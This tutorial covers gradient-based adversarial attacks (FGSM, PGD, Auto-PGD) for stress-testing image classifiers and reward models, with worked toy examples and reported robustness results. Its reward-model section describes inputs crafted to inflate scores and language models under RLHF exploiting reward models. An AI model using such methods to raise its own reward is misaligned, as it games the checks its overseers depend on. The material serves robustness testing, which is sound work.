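# Gradient-based adversarial attacks for testing classifiers and reward models

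## What a gradient-based stress test measures

Gradient-based adversarial attacks search for inputs on which a machine-learning model fails. They compute how the model's output would change if each part of an input changed slightly, then use those derivatives to push the input towards an error. Random testing rarely finds such failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

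The field began with image classifiers and detectors similar to spam filters. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with provable robustness, traces it to two independent results. Biggio and colleagues showed that a small computed change to the input could get past support vector machines and neural networks at test time. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. The word "attack" comes from computer security, but a developer can use the same method to learn how a model behaves in the worst case. Researchers have since applied it to reward models, which score text written by language models. Failure is harder to define for reward models than for classifiers.

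### Scores, margins and perturbations

A classifier takes an input x, for instance an image stored as d pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one score per class (the literature also calls these scores logits). The class with the highest score is the prediction. Write f_j(x) for the score of class j and y for the correct class. The margin is

m(x) = f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x)

and the classifier errs when it is negative. A picture of a cat with scores of 4.1 for "cat", 3.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "fox" has a margin of 0.8.

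An attack also needs a loss, a number that grows as the model does worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy. A softmax step turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. For the cat picture that probability is 0.68 and the loss is 0.385. The negative of the margin can also be the loss, and it tracks errors more closely. Suppose one altered image gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each, while a second gives the correct class 0.45 and another class 0.55. Only the second is an error, but the first has the higher cross-entropy (0.92 against 0.80), so a search that maximises cross-entropy would choose the image that the model still classifies correctly. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses the margin for a different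 reason. Raw scores respond more linearly to the input than probabilities do, which makes the search easier.

The input gradient consists of the partial derivatives of the loss with respect to each input feature, with the model's weights held fixed. Training also uses gradients of the loss, but takes them with respect to the weights. Computing the input gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. It gives an accurate estimate of how the loss changes when the input changes very slightly, but may be misleading for larger changes.

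The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered input and the original, and testers measure its size with one of four norms. For a three-pixel image and the perturbation (0.03, 0, −0.04), the ℓ0 size is 2, the number of changed features; the ℓ1 size is 0.07, the sum of the absolute changes; the ℓ2 size is 0.05, the Euclidean length; and the ℓ∞ size is 0.04, the largest single change. The choice of norm matters because a limit on ℓ0 permits large changes to a few pixels, while a limit on ℓ∞ permits a small change to every pixel.

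### Two ways to pose the search

An attacker would like a confident error and a small perturbation, and the two aims conflict. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attack implementations, sort attacks by which aim they hold fixed. A fixed-budget attack sets a size limit ε and looks for the worst loss inside it:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

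A minimum-norm attack requires an error and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces one:

minimise ‖δ‖_p over δ, subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The last condition in each problem keeps the altered input a valid image. Neither problem is convex for a neural network, so a search can settle on a local optimum that is far from the global one. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) points this out for the second problem.

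The two forms return different amounts of information. Let d*(x) be the smallest perturbation size that causes an error on x, with d*(x) = 0 if the model already gets x wrong. Robust accuracy at a limit ε is the share of test inputs with d*(x) > ε, so a tester who knows d* for every input can find robust accuracy at any limit by counting. Suppose five test images have ℓ∞ distances of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12, in units of 1/255 (one step of an 8-bit pixel). Accuracy is 80% with no perturbation, 60% at a limit of 2, 40% at 4 and 20% at 8. A perfect fixed-budget attack at 8 would show only that accuracy is 20% at that limit, at least 20% at smaller limits and at most 20% at larger ones. To plot accuracy against the limit, the tester has to run the attack again at each limit or, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues suggest, run a binary search on the limit for each image.

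Fixed-budget attacks are still the natural choice when a single limit matters, for instance because a published claim specifies it. Papers most often report the results as an attack success rate, but they calculate it differently. Cinà and colleagues define it as one minus robust accuracy, so inputs the model misclassified before the attack count as successes. Other papers include only inputs that the model initially classified correctly. If a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack breaks 40 of those, the success rate is 60% by the first definition and 50% by the second, while robust accuracy is 40% under both.

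### A worked example in two variables

Real networks have too many inputs for anyone to know d* by inspection. A toy margin with two inputs does not have that problem:

m(u, v) = 1 − u + 0.2v − 3uv

The starting point is (0, 0), where the margin is 1, and u and v may take any value. An error occurs wherever m is at or below 0. (Counting an exact tie as an error means that a nearest error exists, instead of a sequence of points creeping up on one.)

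For ℓ∞, consider the square in which neither variable moves by more than t. With either variable held fixed, m is a straight-line function of the other, so its lowest value on the square lies at a corner. At the corner (t, t) the margin is 1 − 0.8t − 3t², which reaches zero at

t = (−0.8 + √12.64) / 6 ≈ 0.459

At the corner (−t, −t), the margin reaches zero only at t ≈ 0.726, and at the other two corners it never does. The true ℓ∞ distance is therefore about 0.459. For ℓ2, solving m = 0 for v gives v = (1 − u) / (3u − 0.2). Minimising u² + v² along that curve gives a point near (0.523, 0.349), at a distance of about 0.628. A second branch of the curve, where both variables are negative, comes no closer than about 1.0. The same approach gives the distances for the other two norms.

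| Norm | True distance | A nearest error (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.459 | (0.459, 0.459) |
| ℓ2 | 0.628 | (0.523, 0.349) |
| ℓ1 | 0.849 | (0.624, 0.224) |
| ℓ0 | 1 | (1, 0) |

A fixed-budget search also has a correct answer. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the worst margin in the allowed square is 0.49, so the square contains no error. At a limit of 0.5, the worst margin is −0.15, so an error exists. The smallest limit at which an error exists is 0.459, which lies between the two.

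This function's gradient at the starting point is (−1, 0.2), so to first order the margin falls when u rises and v falls. But the nearest errors in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 all require v to rise, because the product term −3uv dominates once both variables are positive. An attack that uses only the initial gradient therefore moves v in the wrong direction.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Anyone can verify a successful attack with one forward pass on the altered input and one measurement of its distance from the original. Together, these prove that an error exists at that distance. In the toy example, the point (1, 0) has a margin of exactly 0, so the true ℓ2 distance is at most 1. The actual distance is 0.628, so this bound is correct but loose.

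A failed search does not prove that no error exists within the limit. The search may have stopped early, got stuck, or followed gradients that carried no useful information (gradient masking), and the outcome looks the same as when there is no error to find. An attack can only lower an estimate of robustness, by removing the inputs on which it succeeds from the robust count. Inputs whose errors it misses stay in the count, so robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound on the true figure. Similarly, the distance reported by a minimum-norm attack is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error.

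Uesato and colleagues distinguish a model's true adversarial risk, which is the expected worst loss within the perturbation limit, from the measured risk, which is the expected loss at the points a particular attack found. The measured risk can never exceed the true risk, and they call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. Ordinary test error doesn't have this problem, because the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate that becomes more accurate with more data. More data doesn't correct a weak attack's underestimate of the risk, and researchers have more than once judged a defence strong because they tested it with a weak attack.

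*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how much a strong attack overestimates the smallest change needed to make a classifier output a chosen wrong label. It used a network small enough for formal proof, with three layers of 24 hidden units, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack was run on ten images with each of the nine wrong digits as target, and a verifier then searched for the true minimum. The verifier finished 38 of the 90 ℓ∞ searches on the ordinarily trained network. On those, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true average was 0.038, an overestimate of about a tenth. In many instances, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what the attack had found. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a worse local minimum, and restarting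 from random nearby points did not help much. The result is fairly reassuring about strong attacks on tiny networks, but it covers only the searches that finished and is weak evidence about networks thousands of times larger.

Proving that no error lies within some radius requires an argument that covers every point in it. For the toy margin, within ℓ2 distance r of the start, the terms −u + 0.2v can lower the margin by at most √1.04 · r, or about 1.02r, and the product term can lower it by at most 1.5r². The margin is therefore positive everywhere within a radius of about 0.544. Brau and colleagues call such a proven radius a certificate. It is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of prediction. Here the true distance, 0.628, lies between the certificate and the attack's distance of 1.

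Deciding exactly whether an error exists within a given limit is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, so exact certificates are impractical for large networks. Faster methods underestimate the distance to the nearest error. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared exact minimum distances on MNIST with the best lower bounds from faster verifiers and found a significant gap in every case, wider for deeper networks. Designers can also build a network so that its scores provably change no faster than a known rate L. For ℓ2, the certificate is then the margin divided by √2 · L, which takes a single forward pass to compute. Any certificate covers only the inputs for which someone computed it, and it guarantees that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct.

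Attacks and certificates together give upper and lower bounds on a model's true robust accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both for networks designed for certification, using AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, for the upper bound. Accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy at every perturbation limit, as it should be if the proofs are correct. Most models have no useful certificate, so testers have only the upper bound.

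### What the tester fixes in advance

The claim that a model is robust is meaningful only if it specifies what the model is robust against. Security researchers call this specification a threat model, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues say it should state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without a threat model, either no experiment could refute the claim or any successful attack would.

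A stress test starts by defining which changes to the input are allowed. For images, the limit is usually on a norm of the change, and the ℓ0 norm is a better fit for binary features. Some problems need a different kind of limit. For example, a malware author can change a program as much as they like if it still does its damage, so the test should limit changes to the program's behaviour instead of the size of the edit.

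The size limit sets the difficulty of the test and also lets the tester reuse each image's original label. An attack can produce thousands of altered images, and the tester doesn't relabel them, but assumes that a change this small leaves a picture of a cat recognisable as a cat. This assumption fails if the limit is too large. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier could beat guessing. A limit of 0.3 often leaves MNIST digits legible, but a limit of 0.2 makes most images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, unrecognisable.

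An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the wrong class that the tester chose beforehand. In the formulas above, a targeted attack replaces the margin condition with the condition that the target class outscores all the others. Any targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted problem is easier in theory. In practice, targeting each wrong class in turn and keeping the best result can work better than a single untargeted search, because lowering the correct class's score and raising a particular wrong class's score lead the search along different paths.

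Computing gradients requires the model's weights, or at least a system that returns derivatives. Testers call this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, which allows only queries. Developers testing their own model have white-box access and little reason not to use it, because a model that withstands a well-informed attacker also withstands a poorly informed one, but not necessarily the reverse. A small number of gradient steps also limits what the tester can find, but unlike limited access, it is a weakness of the test rather than part of the robustness claim, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

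### Reward models and the need for an outside judge

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y) that is meant to reflect the quality of the response. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard recipe. Human raters or automatic checks compare two responses to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Training then fits the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that the first response is the better one is

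P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

with the loss log(1 + exp(r(x, y_rejected) − r(x, y_chosen))). This is cross-entropy for a classifier with two classes, and r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) is its margin. Only the difference enters. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the loss as it was, so a score of 17 means nothing until another response to the same prompt stands beside it.

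Developers use these scores in two main ways, both described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one to keep. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores the language model's responses, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. A process reward model is used in the same ways but scores each step of the reasoning. Both uses favour responses that the reward model scores too highly. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) treats the language model in RLHF as an adversary, because training rewards it for anything that raises the score, whether or not the response deserves it.

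Researchers use a few criteria for a successful attack on a reward model. The one most similar to misclassification is a reversed preference, in which the tester edits a rejected response until it outscores the chosen one. Tamber and colleagues use this criterion for attacks that alter characters, words or tokens. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also counts reversals, but only on pairs that the reward model first ranked correctly. *HARVE* (2026) reports the share of all pairs in which a good response outscores a manipulated one, and counts a tie as a failure. The percentages in these two papers aren't directly comparable, for the same reason as with classifiers.

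When Tamber and colleagues insert an unrelated sentence into a good response, they apply a looser test and count any rise in score as a success, even if no ranking changes. For process reward models, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, require that added tokens not raise the reward of logically flawed reasoning. They also say that, if the model is robust, rephrasing should not change the reward, corrupted logic should lower it, and a language model trained on the reward should get more answers right. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful whenever nonsense text outscores a reference answer that GPT-5 wrote for the same prompt. Their two attacks, which use reinforcement learning rather than gradients to search, succeeded 97.6% and 100% of the time against one top-ranked reward model.

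Each criterion depends on a fact that the reward model cannot provide, such as that a response is worse, a sentence is irrelevant, or a piece of reasoning is invalid. A small perturbation to an image leaves its label unchanged, but changing one token of text can turn a wrong date into the right one. If a rejected response overtakes the chosen one after such a correction, its higher score is justified. A high score is not suspicious in itself either, since good responses are supposed to get one. Tiwari and colleagues trained language models on process rewards until the rewards passed 0.9, but a separate check of the answers to the competition mathematics problems showed that less than 4% were correct.

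Malik and colleagues used several kinds of outside judge to build their benchmark. For factual questions, they kept a label only when two language models independently agreed on it. A short program checked whether responses followed instructions such as "answer without the letter u", and the team verified every mathematics item by hand. They also set aside questions with many equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where reversing a preference between two right answers is not a failure. All these judges can make mistakes, which weakens the asymmetry described above. A successful attack on a reward model proves that a text gets a high score, but the claim that the text is bad is only as reliable as the judge.

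## Single-step attacks and their iterated form

The least compute-intensive way to look for the worst loss within a perturbation limit is to treat the loss as a linear function of the input and solve that easier problem exactly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) did this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard fixed-budget attack, repeats the same step many times with a correction after each.

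### Deriving the step

Write g for the input gradient of the loss at the original input x. For a small perturbation δ,

loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The attack cannot change the first term, so it has to make the rest as large as possible. An ℓ∞ limit ε lets each feature move by up to ε, however far the others move. The best choice is therefore to move every feature by the full ε, upwards if its derivative is positive and downwards if it is negative:

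δ = ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. If a pixel leaves the range from 0 to 1, the attack clips it back.

Under an ℓ2 limit the features share a single allowance, and the sum is largest when δ points in the same direction as the gradient:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

For a step of L2 length ε along the gradient g, the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₂. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) includes this step in its comparison of single-step attacks. The step moves each feature in proportion to its derivative, whereas FGSM moves a pixel that barely affects the loss as far as one that affects it a lot. The paper also describes a targeted step, which subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient of the loss for a chosen wrong class, such as the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

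Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear approximation to explain why adversarial examples exist. Many tiny changes that push a score the same way add up, so their total effect grows with the number of features, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If a linear score gives each one a weight of magnitude 0.01, FGSM with a limit of 8/255 changes the score by about 0.96. Random changes of plus or minus 8/255 mostly cancel and typically change it by about 0.017.

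### When one step is enough

The approximation is exact on a linear model. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, weights (4, 3) and a margin of 2.5 at the starting point. Changing the inputs by a and b gives a margin of 2.5 + 4a + 3b. FGSM lowers both inputs by ε, which leaves a margin of 2.5 − 7ε. This reaches zero at ε = 2.5/7, or about 0.357, which is the true ℓ∞ distance to the boundary. A step of 0.3 leaves a margin of 0.4 and fails, while a step of 0.4 gives −0.3 and succeeds. No other perturbation of the same ℓ∞ size lowers the margin further, so on this model a failed FGSM attack proves that the allowed region contains no misclassified input. The ℓ2 version is also exact. The weight vector has length 5, so the distance is 2.5/5 = 0.5, and the step (−0.4, −0.3) lands exactly on the boundary.

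Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered by FGSM with a limit of 0.25.

The two-variable example from the previous section is not linear. Its margin is

m(u, v) = 1 − u + 0.2v − 3uv

and its gradient at the origin is (−1, 0.2). With the negative of the margin as the loss, FGSM raises u and lowers v by the same amount ε. At a limit of 0.5 the linear approximation predicts that the margin will fall to 0.4. In fact it rises to 1.15, because the product term is positive when u and v have opposite signs. Along the whole line of the step the margin is

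m(ε, −ε) = 1 − 1.2ε + 3ε²

which has its lowest value, 0.88, at ε = 0.2. No step length produces an error, although one exists at a distance of 0.459. The ℓ2 version does no better: its margin never falls below about 0.55. A tester who ran FGSM at ever larger limits would find no error at any of them.

### Starting somewhere else

The problem is the derivative with respect to v, 0.2 − 3u, which is positive at the origin but negative once u exceeds 1/15. At (0.1, 0.1) the gradient of the margin is (−1.3, −0.1), so a step from there raises both variables. A step of 0.5 leads to (0.6, 0.6), which is clipped to the limit of 0.5 in each variable. The margin at (0.5, 0.5) is −0.15, so this attack succeeds, although it also computes only one gradient.

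*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) uses this variant with a random start. The attack draws a perturbation uniformly from the allowed region, computes the gradient at the perturbed input, adds a step of size α in the direction of the gradient's signs, and clips the total perturbation to the limit. In the toy example, a random start and a step of 0.5 find an error about 27% of the time. Ten independent attempts would all miss about 4.5% of the time and take ten times as much computation as one.

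### Projected gradient descent

The more dependable remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues call the version that starts from the original input the basic iterative method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) added a random start and established the name projected gradient descent (PGD). Under an ℓ∞ limit ε, PGD works as follows.

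1. Start at the original input or at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by the step size α in the direction of the sign of its derivative.
4. Clip every feature that is now more than ε from its original value back to that distance, and clip pixels to the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2 until an error turns up or the steps run out.

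For an ℓ2 limit, step 3 moves the point a distance α along the gradient, and step 4 shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it is longer than ε.

On the toy function, PGD from the origin with a step of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 takes this path:

| Step | Point (u, v) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.91 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.80 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.63 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.40 |
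| 5 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.11 |
| 6 | (0.5, 0.4) | −0.02 |

The first step moves v in the wrong direction, as FGSM does, but only by a small amount. At (0.1, −0.1) the derivative with respect to v has changed sign, so the attack raises both variables from then on. The projection acts only at the sixth step, where it holds u at 0.5, and that step produces an error.

The tester chooses the number and size of the steps. For MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, they trained against 7 steps of 2/255 and tested with up to 20. In each case the steps add up to more than the limit. If they added up to less, a run from the original input could never reach the edge of the allowed region.

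The extra steps found many errors that FGSM missed. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

### Random restarts

PGD can still get stuck at a local optimum. From (−0.2, −0.4) on the toy function, both variables fall until the attack reaches (−0.5, −0.5). The margin there is 0.65 and any small allowed move raises it, so the run stays in that corner no matter how many steps remain. In a restart, the tester runs the attack again from a new random point, and counts the input as broken if any run breaks it.

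Mądry and colleagues investigated how much restarts matter by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but the final losses were very similar and had no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that other attacks that use only gradients would not find much better optima, and conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

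Restarts can help even when they reach similar losses, because a small difference in loss can decide whether an input near the boundary is misclassified. On their MNIST network, 40 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with 20. Using 100 steps with a single start reduced it only to 91.8%. The conjecture also assumes that the gradients are informative and that the step size and loss suit the model, and later work found cases where these assumptions fail.

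### Which loss to increase

The previous section showed that cross-entropy can rank a correctly classified image above an error. With only two classes this cannot happen, because cross-entropy then always rises as the margin falls. Its gradient has the same signs as that of the negative margin, so PGD takes the same steps with either. With more classes, the cross-entropy gradient mixes the gradients of all the scores:

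∇loss = −(1 − p_y) ∇f_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇f_i

where p_i is the probability of class i. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, 1 − p_y and every other p_i are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Taking the sign removes the effect of a small gradient, but not of one that the computer rounds to exactly zero.

Rescaling the scores is enough to cause this. The cat picture from the previous section has scores of 4.1, 3.3 and 0.2. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 changes none of the classifier's predictions, but the probability of "dog" becomes so small that standard arithmetic stores it as zero, and the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel, which made PGD ineffective, and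 dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate measurement. (Later sections return to this kind of gradient masking.)

The negative margin, which Croce and Hein call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, avoids the vanishing probabilities but still grows and shrinks with the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(f_y − max_{j≠y} f_j) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎)

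where f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat picture this is −0.8/3.9, or about −0.21, and it stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 1,000 or raised by 10. The formula needs at least three classes, so it does not carry over directly to a choice between two responses.

The effect of the loss varies between models. Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness and found an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. The margin did not improve on cross-entropy on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, where accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with the margin and 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy. No loss is best on every model, so running an attack with two of them is a reasonable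 precaution.

### Choosing the step size automatically

A poorly chosen step size can also make PGD miss an error. If PGD starts from the origin of the toy function with a step of 0.5 instead of 0.1, it moves to (0.5, −0.5). The gradient there points back toward the origin, so the second step undoes the first. The attack then alternates between these two points forever, so adding steps does not help.

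Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that the tester has to choose only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed region, and reduces it when progress slows. Each update combines 75% of the ordinary PGD move with 25% of the previous move, a form of momentum that smooths out sudden reversals. At fixed checkpoints the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

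- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best point found so far. The checkpoints get closer together as the run goes on. In a 100-step run, they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and refines its best candidate later. A run with more steps explores for longer, and its loss rises more slowly but ends higher.

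On the toy function with a limit of 0.5, momentum alone breaks the cycle. APGD starts from the origin with a step size of 1 and reaches (0.5, 0.5) on its fifth step, long before the first checkpoint of a 100-step run. On real networks, Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD that differed in step size and use of momentum. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks. Many of the exceptions were defences with masked gradients, where PGD's largest step size worked best.

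### What a single step is good for

FGSM is a sensible first check because it requires only one gradient computation per input. If a network fails it badly, that is enough to show the network isn't robust, without testing a stronger attack. With a limit of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues caused an ordinarily trained MNIST network to misclassify 89.4% of altered digits. High accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness, because an iterated attack can succeed where FGSM fails. On the larger ImageNet photographs, Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 63% to 69% under FGSM and more than 99% under an iterated attack that aimed at the least likely class.

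Single-step examples also transfer well from one network to another, which helps a tester who has no access to the target's gradients. Kurakin and colleagues built examples on one ImageNet network and kept only those that fooled it. Between 47% and 59% of the FGSM examples also fooled a second network, compared with 9% to 15% of those from the iterated least-likely-class attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks may fit the details of one network too closely.

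The other main use is adversarial training, which replaces some or all of the training inputs with adversarial examples computed against the current weights. The attack runs on every batch, so training against 7-step PGD takes eight backward passes per batch, seven for the attack and one for the weights, while training against FGSM takes two. In early work, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM training to cut their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they measured this with the same attack they had trained against, and later researchers found two ways such a measurement can be misleading.

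### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples and then tested it with FGSM. The attack made the images easier to classify. The classifier correctly labeled 76.6% of the original photographs and 88.7% of the altered ones, in which each pixel value could change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reports that networks trained on FGSM examples can classify such examples more accurately than clean images, an effect it calls label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the perturbation follows a simple, predictable pattern, so the network can learn to recover the label from the pattern. In the paper's experiments, the effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label or took several steps. The paper advises against evaluating robustness with FGSM in its usual form,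 and recommends that testers who use a single-step attack replace the true label with the network's own prediction.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) questions part of this explanation, because it reports the same effect in networks trained on attacks that don't use the true labels. It points instead to the shape of the loss after single-step training, when the gradient can reverse a short way along the step, so going further lowers the loss. The toy function behaves this way without any training, and at any limit above 0.4, FGSM increases its margin. The two explanations are compatible, since a network could learn both to recognize the pattern and to reshape its loss in this way.

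Removing the leak did not make single-step training work against stronger attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained another classifier with single steps towards the least likely class, which do not use the true label. At a perturbation limit of 8, its accuracy was about 74% under the attack used in training but only 3.0% under the iterated version, compared with 1.8% for an ordinarily trained network.

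### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2017 many researchers thought FGSM training was not worth pursuing. Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation limits it gave no robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues revisited FGSM training, adding the random start described above. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against several attacks at a limit of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts.

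| Attack used in training | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

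The zeros come from a sudden collapse, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes fairly robust at first, then loses all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). The collapse can't be detected from accuracy on ordinary images or under FGSM. Wong and colleagues recommended running 5 steps of PGD on a single batch of training data after each epoch and stopping training as soon as accuracy under this attack drops.

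Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse in robustness around epoch 23 of an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before then, the two attacks had been almost equally strong, and the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have seen accuracy under attack double and missed the network's complete failure under PGD.

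They also measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the limit. A cosine of 1 means the loss is locally linear, so FGSM is exact. The cosine dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Training had made the loss so curved that a single step no longer found the errors, and the network then scored well on the failed attacks it was training on. The same thing happened in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

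The random start raised the largest perturbation limit at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again zero. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by exposing the network to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but forcing every perturbation into a corner of the allowed region, where FGSM perturbations also lie. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential. They argued instead that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Results for plain FGSM with a shorter step supported this. With early stopping, cutting the step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised accuracy from 36.35% to 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the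 random start.

Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the two gradients point in different directions. It prevented the collapse at every limit they tried, but training took about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

### Single-step training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still treats the collapse as an open problem. *SORA* (2026) describes robustness to multi-step attacks falling to zero within a few epochs, and reviews remedies such as random noise, extra loss penalties and step sizes that adapt during training.

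Researchers have not agreed on what causes the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack step begins to lower the loss on a few training examples, as it does on the toy function, instead of raising it. A penalty on these examples prevented the collapse with little overhead. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern, here the FGSM perturbation itself. Kurakin and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for label leaking ten years earlier. These accounts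 describe different aspects of the collapse, and some of the effects they describe may be consequences of the curved loss rather than competing explanations.

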